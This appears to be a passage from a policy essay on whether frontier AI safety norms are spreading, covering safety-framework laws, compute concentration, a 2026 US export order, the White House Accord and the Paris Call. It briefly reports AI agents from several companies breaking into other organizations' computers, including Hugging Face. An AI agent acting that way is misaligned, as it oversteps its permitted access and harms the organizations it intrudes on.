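The frameworks became part of the law soon after companies started publishing them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to have a safety framework. California followed with SB 53, which requires large developers to publish one. New York's RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

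| Law | In force | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Yes, but the code binds only companies that sign it | Review the framework at least once a year and send each update to the AI Office within five business days | The AI Office can supervise developers and fine them under the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a framework, publish material changes within 30 days with a justification, and report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
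| New York, RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Independent audits every year from 2028 |

Under California's law, a company can now be liable for breaking a policy that it wrote itself. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a policy includes a phrase such as "where appropriate", the company's lawyers could argue that it complied. A million-dollar penalty is also small for a company that spends billions on training.

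Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. Zhu does not find clear evidence of this. Weakening made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments in three revisions before the California law took effect and 72 percent in five afterwards. But eight revisions are a small sample, and companies could have started weakening their promises in anticipation of the law. The strict rate of silent revision also rose slightly, from 60 percent to 67. A company can meet the duty to justify a revision by giving a general reason for it, without listing the changes.

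A company can also keep its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. When it revised the policy in 2026, it moved its commitments on security audits to the framework, and Zhu found that its account of the revision did not connect the two. The commitments still existed, but a reader of the policy would have had trouble finding them.

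Companies could do something similar across borders. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere while giving thorough risk assessments to European regulators and very little to others, because paperwork is cheap compared with training. They also cite an opposing argument that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so it is cheaper for a signatory to follow them worldwide. Companies will probably vary their paperwork by region but keep the safeguards they build into a model everywhere they sell it.

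### Did the governments that promoted the norm bind themselves?

Governments praised the companies' promises in Seoul, but most have not required developers to keep them. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills of 20 middle-power jurisdictions, up to July 30, 2026, for rules on general-purpose AI. They looked for rules on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibitions and ways of detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had rules on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 percent of the rules were in binding law.

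The rules on testing come closest to what the companies promised. Schwab and colleagues found 136 such rules, 90 of which allowed or required the organization to assess itself. Only six of the 136 were binding. Two of those six, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, required the company that built a model to evaluate it.

The study covers nine of the eleven parties to the Seoul leaders' declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces. The EU and South Korea have imposed binding duties on developers, and EU law applies directly in France and Germany. Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore have not legally required developers to evaluate their models.

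Of the two hosts, South Korea requires AI businesses in general to assess and manage risks, although its law does not mention catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons. Britain names more kinds of risk than any other jurisdiction outside the EU, but only in documents that make recommendations or describe the government's own monitoring, and its institute still relies on companies' consent.

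Several governments outside the leaders' group have drafted stricter rules than they have passed. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would require developers to assess or test their models. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they did not expect Chile's 2024 bill to advance in its present form.

These governments have a partial excuse. The policy researcher Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, argues that middle powers can't do much to restrain frontier developers and should concentrate on how people use the models. This argument is reasonable for Chile, since a company could withdraw from its market, but weaker for Britain, where Google DeepMind has its head office.

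The study may also understate what some governments achieve without binding law, because Schwab and colleagues recorded what the rules require on paper and did not check whether anyone follows them. A Japanese expert said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Schwab and colleagues also took many of their categories from EU law, which helps explain why the EU does so well in the study.

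The other binding rules come from California, New York and Illinois, which are not sovereign states, the kind Finnemore and Sikkink mean, and were not participants in the summit. A count of national governments would miss them. Yet California probably has more power over frontier developers than most of the countries in the study, because several of the biggest developers are based there.

### Do companies comply when it is costly?

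A law can make a company publish a framework that nobody inside believes in. If companies had internalized the norm, they would follow their frameworks even when doing so seriously hurt their interests, their safety staff would apply the same standards whichever company employed them, and people inside and outside the companies would treat departures from the frameworks as breaches.

The most demanding part of the Seoul promise commits companies not to develop or release a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers complained, among other things, that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

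The companies can keep arguing that slowing down alone is too risky, but a rule that a company follows only while its rivals do is closer to a truce than an internalized norm. Stelling and colleagues already warned that if companies measure risk relative to one another, all their standards can fall together.

xAI's conduct in 2025 is an even worse sign. Its draft framework set specific thresholds for some capabilities. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and it did not publish the usual report of test results, although it had committed to sharing them. The final framework came out the following month without those thresholds. xAI could say that a draft did not bind it, but a company that took the thresholds seriously would at least have explained why it no longer needed them.

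However, companies do sometimes give up money or speed for the sake of safety or principle. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract when concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model. OpenAI lost time when it paused in September 2026. These decisions are weaker evidence that safety frameworks constrain companies, because Anthropic's refusal concerned what a customer could do with its model and OpenAI's pause followed a security failure. A clearer test would be whether a company held back a finished, profitable model because it had crossed a published threshold, while a rival released something similar.

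### Do safety staff act as a profession?

Finnemore and Sikkink note that professional training teaches doctors to value life above all else and soldiers to sacrifice it for strategic goals. They add that people who repeatedly work together on technical tasks can develop habits of trust that gradually change what they consider normal. People who test AI models for different companies, institutes and nonprofits do a lot of this kind of work.

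Frontier companies have developed some common standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, found that most published frameworks use slight variations on one biological threshold. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them. This agreement among competitors is encouraging, though they may have copied one another, and each could interpret "significantly" differently.

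Doctors and engineers also have some authority that doesn't come from their employer, but AI safety staff have very little. The Future of Life Institute's report recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. Among the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied, only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of a risk executive, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

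A dispute at OpenAI showed how much depends on the employer. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

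The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

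Outsiders can't judge which side is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company had allowed them to share. OpenAI could have good reasons to restrict some information even from an evaluator, for example if it would help someone steal a model. If the researchers' account is accurate, they acted much as members of a profession would, by putting a duty to outside oversight above their employer's wishes.

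In either case, no professional body could settle the matter. A doctor accused of breaching confidentiality can appeal to rules the hospital did not write, and a medical board may hear the case. AI safety researchers have no comparable rules or board, so OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment.

### Do people treat breaches as breaches?

If the norm has force, breaking it should bring disapproval or even stigma. The Midas Project expressed disapproval after the Seoul deadline, calling on governments and civil society to stop companies from gaining a good reputation from promises they did not keep. Stigma is harder to find. Mistral failed to publish a framework and still does business as usual.

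The companies have responded to criticism in different ways. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened commitments that once applied regardless of what others did. Under Finnemore and Sikkink's test of justification, this suggests that Anthropic still considers itself answerable to the norm. xAI did not explain its revisions, which is more consistent with indifference. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls. It also said that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. Mistral is therefore disputing who should be responsible for safety, and its argument would apply to any norm that makes the developer decide what is safe.

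Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of strengthened ones. Sociologists call such a gap between what an organization displays and what it does "decoupling". Companies may expect people to disapprove of weaker promises, which would mean that the norm has some force. But Zhu warns against inferring intent, because the people who write the announcements may be more enthusiastic about the new measures they have worked on.

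Whatever the reason, it is difficult to criticize a breach when the promise has changed. The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 may face this problem every year, because an auditor who reads only the current framework will treat every earlier weakening as normal. Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies showing every change to the text for most of its revisions, but not for its largest, in which Zhu counted 86 material changes.

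## What commercial concentration does to both theories

The safety frameworks of about a dozen companies matter so much because hardly anyone else develops frontier models. Both theories were based on cases where the relevant activity was spread much more evenly. Every country had women who could not vote, and nearly every country had an army that might use land mines. A few companies in two countries do almost all frontier AI work, so several steps in both theories fail or weaken.

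### How few companies and countries are involved

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026). The best available measure of this control is the computing power of specialized AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates it from customs records, which works because Taiwan packages almost all advanced AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 percent everywhere else.

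The American share is growing. The United States acquired 78 percent of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report by Yam News on the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average.

Ownership is just as lopsided. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' combined share at just over 5 percent. OpenAI rents most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents most of its own from Google and Amazon. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total computing power, according to Stanford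 HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Governments spend far less on AI infrastructure than the largest technology companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), though not all of it is for AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, estimates that governments worldwide will spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure over five years.

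The leading models are American too. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three places (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

### Counting states by weight

The usual threshold of 65 states gives the United States the same weight as Nauru. An alternative is to give each state a weight equal to its share of frontier computing power. Let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the share of state *i*, and let *A* be the set of states that have adopted a norm. The share of computing power the norm covers is then

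*C*(*A*) = the sum of *w*<sub>*i*</sub> over every state *i* in *A*.

If every *w*<sub>*i*</sub> were 1/193, this would be the ordinary count. With Epoch AI's estimates as weights, the results are very different.

| Adopters | Share of UN members | Share of AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 65 states, without the United States and China | 33.7% | At most 18% |
| All 191 states except the United States and China | 99.0% | At most 18% |
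| United States alone | 0.5% | 72% |
| China alone | 0.5% | About 10% |
| United States and China | 1.0% | About 82% |

The United States alone therefore covers at least four times as much computing power as the 65 states. Those states reach 18 percent only if they include every other country with a significant number of AI chips. If their shares were average for the 191 states, they would cover about 6 percent. All 191 together may cover slightly less than 18 percent, because Taiwan is not a UN member.

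The weighted count also changes what a tipping point could be. All states other than the United States make up only about 28 percent of the weighted total, so a norm on frontier AI cannot reach one-third coverage without the United States and passes that mark as soon as the United States adopts it. Finnemore and Sikkink's hypothesis about a third of states then adds nothing to their other hypothesis about tipping, which concerns critical states.

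We can also measure this concentration by calculating the "effective number" of countries, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Political scientists use the same formula to count how many parties matter in a parliament. Ten countries with equal shares would give an effective number of ten. For AI computing power the number is slightly under two, so a theory about how behavior spreads through a large population of states has almost no population to apply to.

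### What the weights leave out

The Chinese figure is uncertain. Another Epoch AI dataset, which counts known clusters of chips, put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025, with marginal shares for Germany, Japan and France. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such data as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, based on evidence such as interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips in China. The world total was about 20 million H100 equivalents in May 2026.

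None of this would change the comparison much. Even if China's true share were 20 percent and the whole difference came out of the American share, the United States alone would still cover 62 percent.

A more serious problem is that the weights count all AI computing power, and frontier developers use only part of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports this, though it cautions that its estimates for individual developers are tentative. The remaining computing power trains smaller models, runs finished ones or does other work, such as recommending videos. A narrower measure would count only the computing power used to train notable models. The writer Dror Poleg charted this from another Epoch AI database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. The 65 states would cover almost none of the computing power counted this way.

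A country may also host chips that it does not control. A data center in the Gulf that an American company owns counts toward the Gulf state's share, but the company may answer mainly to the US government. Similarly, chips that a Chinese developer rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share. How much weight to give these shares depends on whether a norm would take effect through the country where the chips are or the country where the developer has its head office.

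Measuring a norm's reach by the share of computing power it covers works least well for open-weight models. A company needs many chips to train a frontier model, but once it publishes the weights, anyone with a modest number of chips can run the model or remove its safeguards. A norm against releasing dangerous weights could cover 90 percent of the world's computing power and still fail if one developer in the other 10 percent released them. Computing power is also only loosely related to capability. China has about a tenth of the world's total, yet in British tests its open models were only months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

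These weights are wrong for some norms. For a norm against police use of facial recognition, it would make more sense to weight countries by population, and India would then count for more than the United States.

### Peer pressure and expertise

In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, states that adopt a norm late do so because their leaders want legitimacy and the esteem of other leaders. Company executives also want esteem, but mostly from investors, customers, other executives and the engineers they hope to hire. OpenAI is not a state, so governments cannot pressure it to follow a norm by questioning its standing as one.

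Foreign criticism can still reach a company through its home government. Most of the world's frontier AI comes from companies with the same home government, and if that government rejects the criticism, the pressure stops there. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reaches a similar conclusion about AI hacking tools. It finds coalitions of like-minded states "instrumental for norm-setting" but expects them to have limited impact while the main powers are unwilling to accept constraints on their capabilities.

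Middle-power theory has a similar problem with expertise. In the theory, a country with a small foreign service leads by knowing its chosen subject better than others do. Australian economists could work out the cost of European farm policy from published figures, and British scientists could measure the ozone layer without needing DuPont's permission. But the developer of an unreleased AI model has nearly all the facts about it, so a government that wants to propose a limit may have to ask the companies where to set it.

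CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers, and asks Congress for more public computing power. Poorer governments will find it harder still to pay for independent research. Britain is a partial exception, since its institute has tested dozens of models and found weaknesses in them. But the institute usually sees a model only after the company has decided how to train it.

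### Why holding out can pay

A norm cascade happens only if staying out becomes increasingly uncomfortable for late adopters. Suppose *n* states or companies already follow a norm. A holdout loses *s*(*n*) by staying out, through criticism, lost esteem or penalties, and gains *g*(*n*). It will keep holding out as long as *g*(*n*) is larger than *s*(*n*).

As women's suffrage spread, *g* hardly changed. A government gained nothing more from denying women the vote when its neighbors stopped doing so, but it faced more criticism, so each adoption made the next more likely. As a limit on AI capability spreads, *g* grows along with the criticism, because each rival that holds back leaves more customers, and perhaps more military advantage, for a developer that does not. The norm then spreads only if the penalty for staying out rises faster than the gain, as it did for CFCs under the Montreal Protocol's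 trade measures.

China may gain less from holding out than American officials fear. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. By 2028 that could fall to around 1 percent if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Chinese companies could probably close a gap of several months if American ones stopped advancing, but they would find it much harder to pull far ahead. American developers are better placed to exploit one another's restraint, because several of them have the chips to do it.

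### June 2026: when the supplier's government says no

Middle powers also use the product they want to restrain. Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, the more limited public version (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the order to June 12 and says the Commerce Department used its powers over exports. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Anthropic suspended the models for all users, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to sort its customers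 by nationality. The models came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 for a time at the government's request.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this kind of power "weaponized interdependence". TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Compute Hierarchy* explains that globalization produced a few hubs, such as the system that clears dollar payments, through which most cross-border activity has to pass. Whoever controls a hub can watch its traffic and cut users off. A frontier model that foreign banks and ministries reach over the internet is such a hub.

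This puts a government that promotes AI norms in an awkward position. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defensive systems. A government that asks Washington to accept limits on American companies therefore also relies on Washington to keep supplying the tools that protect its hospitals. This dependence could let Washington switch off part of the country's computer security overnight, which even a close defense ally cannot usually do.

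The episode is only weak evidence that Washington would use this power against countries that promote norms. The order applied to all foreigners, whatever their governments thought about AI rules, and it lasted 19 days. Britain still spoke out, with Burnham calling for global rules at the United Nations that September despite Trump's opposition.

It also showed that a government can make a frontier company withdraw a finished, profitable model almost immediately. No summit declaration has had a comparable effect. A norm adopted by the US government could therefore take effect at the leading companies very quickly, even if they opposed it.

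Dependence will matter more in some futures than in others. Winter-Levy and colleagues of the Carnegie Endowment build four scenarios based on how fast the frontier advances and the size of the "frontier premium", or the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. They call the scenarios Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The leading companies have learned to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies push to restrict the best systems.

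A country that loses access to frontier models suffers much less if they are only slightly better than open models, because it can switch to an open one. The British figures on hacking suggest that open models lag by only a few months and that the lag is shrinking. But a few months is a larger gap in ability when models improve quickly. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* advises separating uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need the frontier. A tax office translating letters belongs in the first group, while a team defending a power grid against the newest models probably belongs in the second.

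### Fewer parties to persuade

Concentration might make a norm easier to establish. The campaign against land mines had to win over more than a hundred governments, but an agreement between two governments could cover about 82 percent of AI computing power. CFC production was similarly concentrated in a few companies. In *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), Krasodomski argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs the support of the United States and China.

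The small number of parties is a good reason to think that norms on frontier AI are possible, though a much weaker reason to expect middle powers to bring them about. It makes negotiation simpler, but it also gives each party something close to a veto. In a campaign with a hundred potential supporters, an organizer who fails with one can try the next. If Britain fails to persuade the United States, it has no alternative partner, because no coalition without the United States gets past 28 percent.

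The people best placed to persuade the US government are mostly Americans, including voters, members of Congress, state legislators and the companies themselves. A middle power can still provide a meeting place where neither superpower loses face, or a test that both trust. These are a facilitator's tasks, and they help only once Washington and Beijing have some interest in agreeing.

### Access to large markets

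A government that can't regulate a developer in the developer's home country may still be able to regulate what it sells abroad. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that Europe is "not a powerless bystander", partly because its market is so large. The EU's AI Act already regulates what foreign developers sell in Europe, and the safeguards they adopt for Europe may also reach customers elsewhere.

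Market power works best on products people already use. A government can require a chatbot to protect children, or refuse to buy a system whose maker does not report incidents, and the seller must then comply or leave the market. Market power works less well on development. The leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell and use them for their own research. A company does not need European customers for a model it uses only internally, and some of the most serious risks, such as AI that speeds up AI research, would first appear during that internal use.

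Scarce computing power also weakens the buyer's bargaining position. CNAS describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power and says more factories take years to build. A developer that already cannot serve all its customers loses little by leaving a small market, though losing the whole EU would hurt its business.

The June withdrawal exposed a further limit to the leverage that market access gives a government. The government can threaten to refuse a product that the seller wants to sell, but that threat has no force when Washington has already blocked the sale.

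### The chip supply chain

American companies depend on suppliers in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips. ORF America's *Beyond ASML* reports that three Japanese companies, JSR, Shin-Etsu Chemical and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, dominate the supply of photoresists, the light-sensitive chemicals without which those machines are useless. South Korea is a major producer of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data fast enough. The Bennett School argues that such a position can give a country far more leverage than its ordinary diplomatic weight.

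The Dutch and Japanese cases provide a test, because both governments have restricted exports. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study based on interviews with former American and Dutch officials, treats ASML as a "most likely" case. If a middle power cannot gain influence from ASML, it probably cannot gain it from any other company. The United States and the Netherlands negotiated from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's immersion machines, which are one generation behind its best, and the Dutch agreed to restrict sales to China. In 2023 the United States also persuaded Japan to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. According to the MIT Center for International Studies, some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo worried that this would provoke Beijing and hurt companies that rely on Chinese customers.

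In both cases a middle power used its chokepoint for an American purpose. One reason is that the dependence is mutual. GZERO Media (2023) explained that the United States could deny ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron key components for their machines. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, which Brookings also discusses, the United States also claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. If the Dutch government tried to withhold machines from American customers, ASML would risk losing the parts it needs to build them.

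Still, the Netherlands seems to have had enough influence to limit what it gave up to Washington, though far less than it would need to change American AI policy. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of ASML's sales of immersion machines in 2024, and complains that China uses them to make small numbers of near-frontier chips at high cost. If the Netherlands had given Washington everything it wanted, ASML would not have kept so much of that trade.

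Each link in the chain also depends on the next. A growing share of South Korean chip exports goes to Taiwan, where TSMC leads in packaging memory together with AI processors (Wang, 2026, *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging*). A Korean embargo would first hit Taiwan and Korea's own exporters. Withholding machines or chemicals would affect only future chips, while the millions already in data centers would keep running.

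These governments also have a better use for their leverage than promoting norms. Winter-Levy and colleagues argue that holding a supply-chain chokepoint would help middle powers in almost every future, and most where AI threatens them most, but they recommend it chiefly as a way to keep access to the best models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) likewise advises countries to invest in one or two specialties and trade them for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or computing power. A country can threaten to withhold its memory chips to get access to Mythos or to get Mythos tested independently, but it will struggle to win both with the same threat, and after June 2026 most governments would choose access.

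### Pooling demand and building together

Middle powers could also act as one large customer. Brookings concedes that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but argues that together they can preserve real choice. Its proposals include binding reciprocal procurement, in which governments commit to buying from one another's suppliers. This would give a European or Korean company the steady income it needs to grow. Because the commitment is binding, a member could not easily switch to an American company that offered a discount.

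Scale is a problem for a buyers' club. Chatham House calculates that the EU's €20 billion for computing infrastructure is about 5 percent of the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a project to build data centers for OpenAI. Buyers also bargain best when sellers have stock they can't sell, but AI chips are scarce. CNAS concludes that this scarcity gives the United States greater leverage over where the chips go. The club could still insist on conditions such as incident reports when buying ordinary government software, because many companies compete for that business.

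A bolder plan is for mid-sized economies to develop frontier models together instead of buying access to them. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that such models could be competitive, and that existing and planned computing power in Europe and elsewhere would probably be enough to build them. According to Reed's interview summary, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a similar plan for a group of allied democracies would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay.

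That is affordable for rich countries acting together, since the four American companies plan to spend more than that in 2026 alone. The chips are harder to get. Countries outside the United States and China together have at most 18 percent of the world's AI computing power. Some of it is in data centers that American companies own, and existing users would have to give up their share. New chips would mostly come from American designers, under American export rules, so the US government would have to tolerate the project for years before it made anyone less dependent on the United States.

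If it succeeded, it would be the best protection against a repeat of what happened in June 2026. It would also add one more developer to the race that the norms are meant to slow. Its members would have to decide whether to hold their own model to limits that American and Chinese companies had not accepted.

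## Do norms explain the outcomes better than state power or AI incidents?

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". That phrase fits norm theory, but state power or AI incidents could explain the accord without norms. The companies signed at the invitation of the government with the most power over them, and several had recently admitted that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computers.

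### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Persuasion changes outcomes gradually, governments justify their conduct in the norm's terms, and later adopters follow without pressure at home | Governments drop a standard as soon as their leaders change |
| State power | Outcomes change when Washington or Beijing changes its position | Demanding rules spread against the wishes of both |
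| Incidents | Governments and companies act soon after a visible failure, with measures that fit it | Major action in quiet periods, or serious failures that change nothing |

Evidence from before the hacking incidents of 2026 counts against all three explanations. Seven American companies made safety commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and eight more joined them that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). No failure comparable to the 2026 incidents had occurred, so incidents are not necessary for action. O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press attributed the public's concern to a surge of investment in tools that could write and draw convincingly.

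Norm theory has trouble explaining the American reversals that followed. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026). American support for the summit texts and for UN resolutions on military AI also fell away under Trump. Persuasion doesn't work that fast in either direction, so these reversals are good evidence for the power explanation.

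California's law on safety frameworks is the best evidence that norms explain the outcomes. It took effect in January 2026, months before the hacks and under a federal administration that disliked state rules on AI. The practice began as company policy, became part of the Seoul commitments, and then became law without a disaster or federal help. Power could also explain the law, since California has power over the companies based there, but that explanation is no longer about Washington and Beijing.

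### The White House Accord

The accord consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the controls work. An independent board committee should receive everyone's reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

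The accord's text clearly reflects the incidents. It says companies should ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", wording that Mascellino connects to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also interprets the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

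The state-power explanation fits the accord's content but not its origin. Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and the accord creates no legal duties, although it allows that laws may make sense later. But the idea came from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated a draft, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support, and officials helped shape the text. This looks more like companies choosing their own rules than a government imposing them. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

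The accord did not win any new companies over to the norms, because all six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX) had already joined the Seoul commitments. It is less demanding than the Seoul text in some ways, because its four layers include no thresholds for dangerous capabilities and no promise to withhold a model. It is more demanding on auditors and boards, where many safety frameworks had been weak.

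Norms may also have competed with each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had been calling publicly for slower development, and the accord gave the industry a milder standard that everyone present could accept without slowing down. Amodei signed but said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

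The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to do:

- by December 31, 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls
- by January 31, 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

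The auditors have no deadline, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines by February even if no outsider had completed an assessment.

### The Paris Call

President Macron's meeting on November 9 brought together around 50 participants in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. Early press reports counted six countries and ten companies as signatories of the resulting Paris Call, but Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. The countries are Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had hacked.

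| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Trump and six companies | Nine governments and nine companies |
| Main promises by companies | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee | Disclosure of known risks, support for outside evaluation "where appropriate", and ways to shut models down |
| Main promises by governments | None | Common methods of evaluation, and safe channels for whistleblowers |
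| Deadlines | None at first, then two sets | None |
| Who follows up | A task force of senior officials | Nobody named |

Parts of the Paris Call go further than the accord. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model during training and internal use, when outsiders would not normally know that anything was wrong. The signatories also agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings. But the text doesn't define sensitive findings or make anyone responsible for collecting the results. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

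Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both documents. The power explanation predicts something like this, because companies have more reason to please Washington than Paris. But LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google and Nvidia, which are missing from the Paris list, agreed to the Dumfries House Principles in December. A nonprofit drafted these ten principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The two companies are evidently willing to sign a text from abroad, although a nonprofit's text is less likely to lead to regulation than one signed by heads of government.

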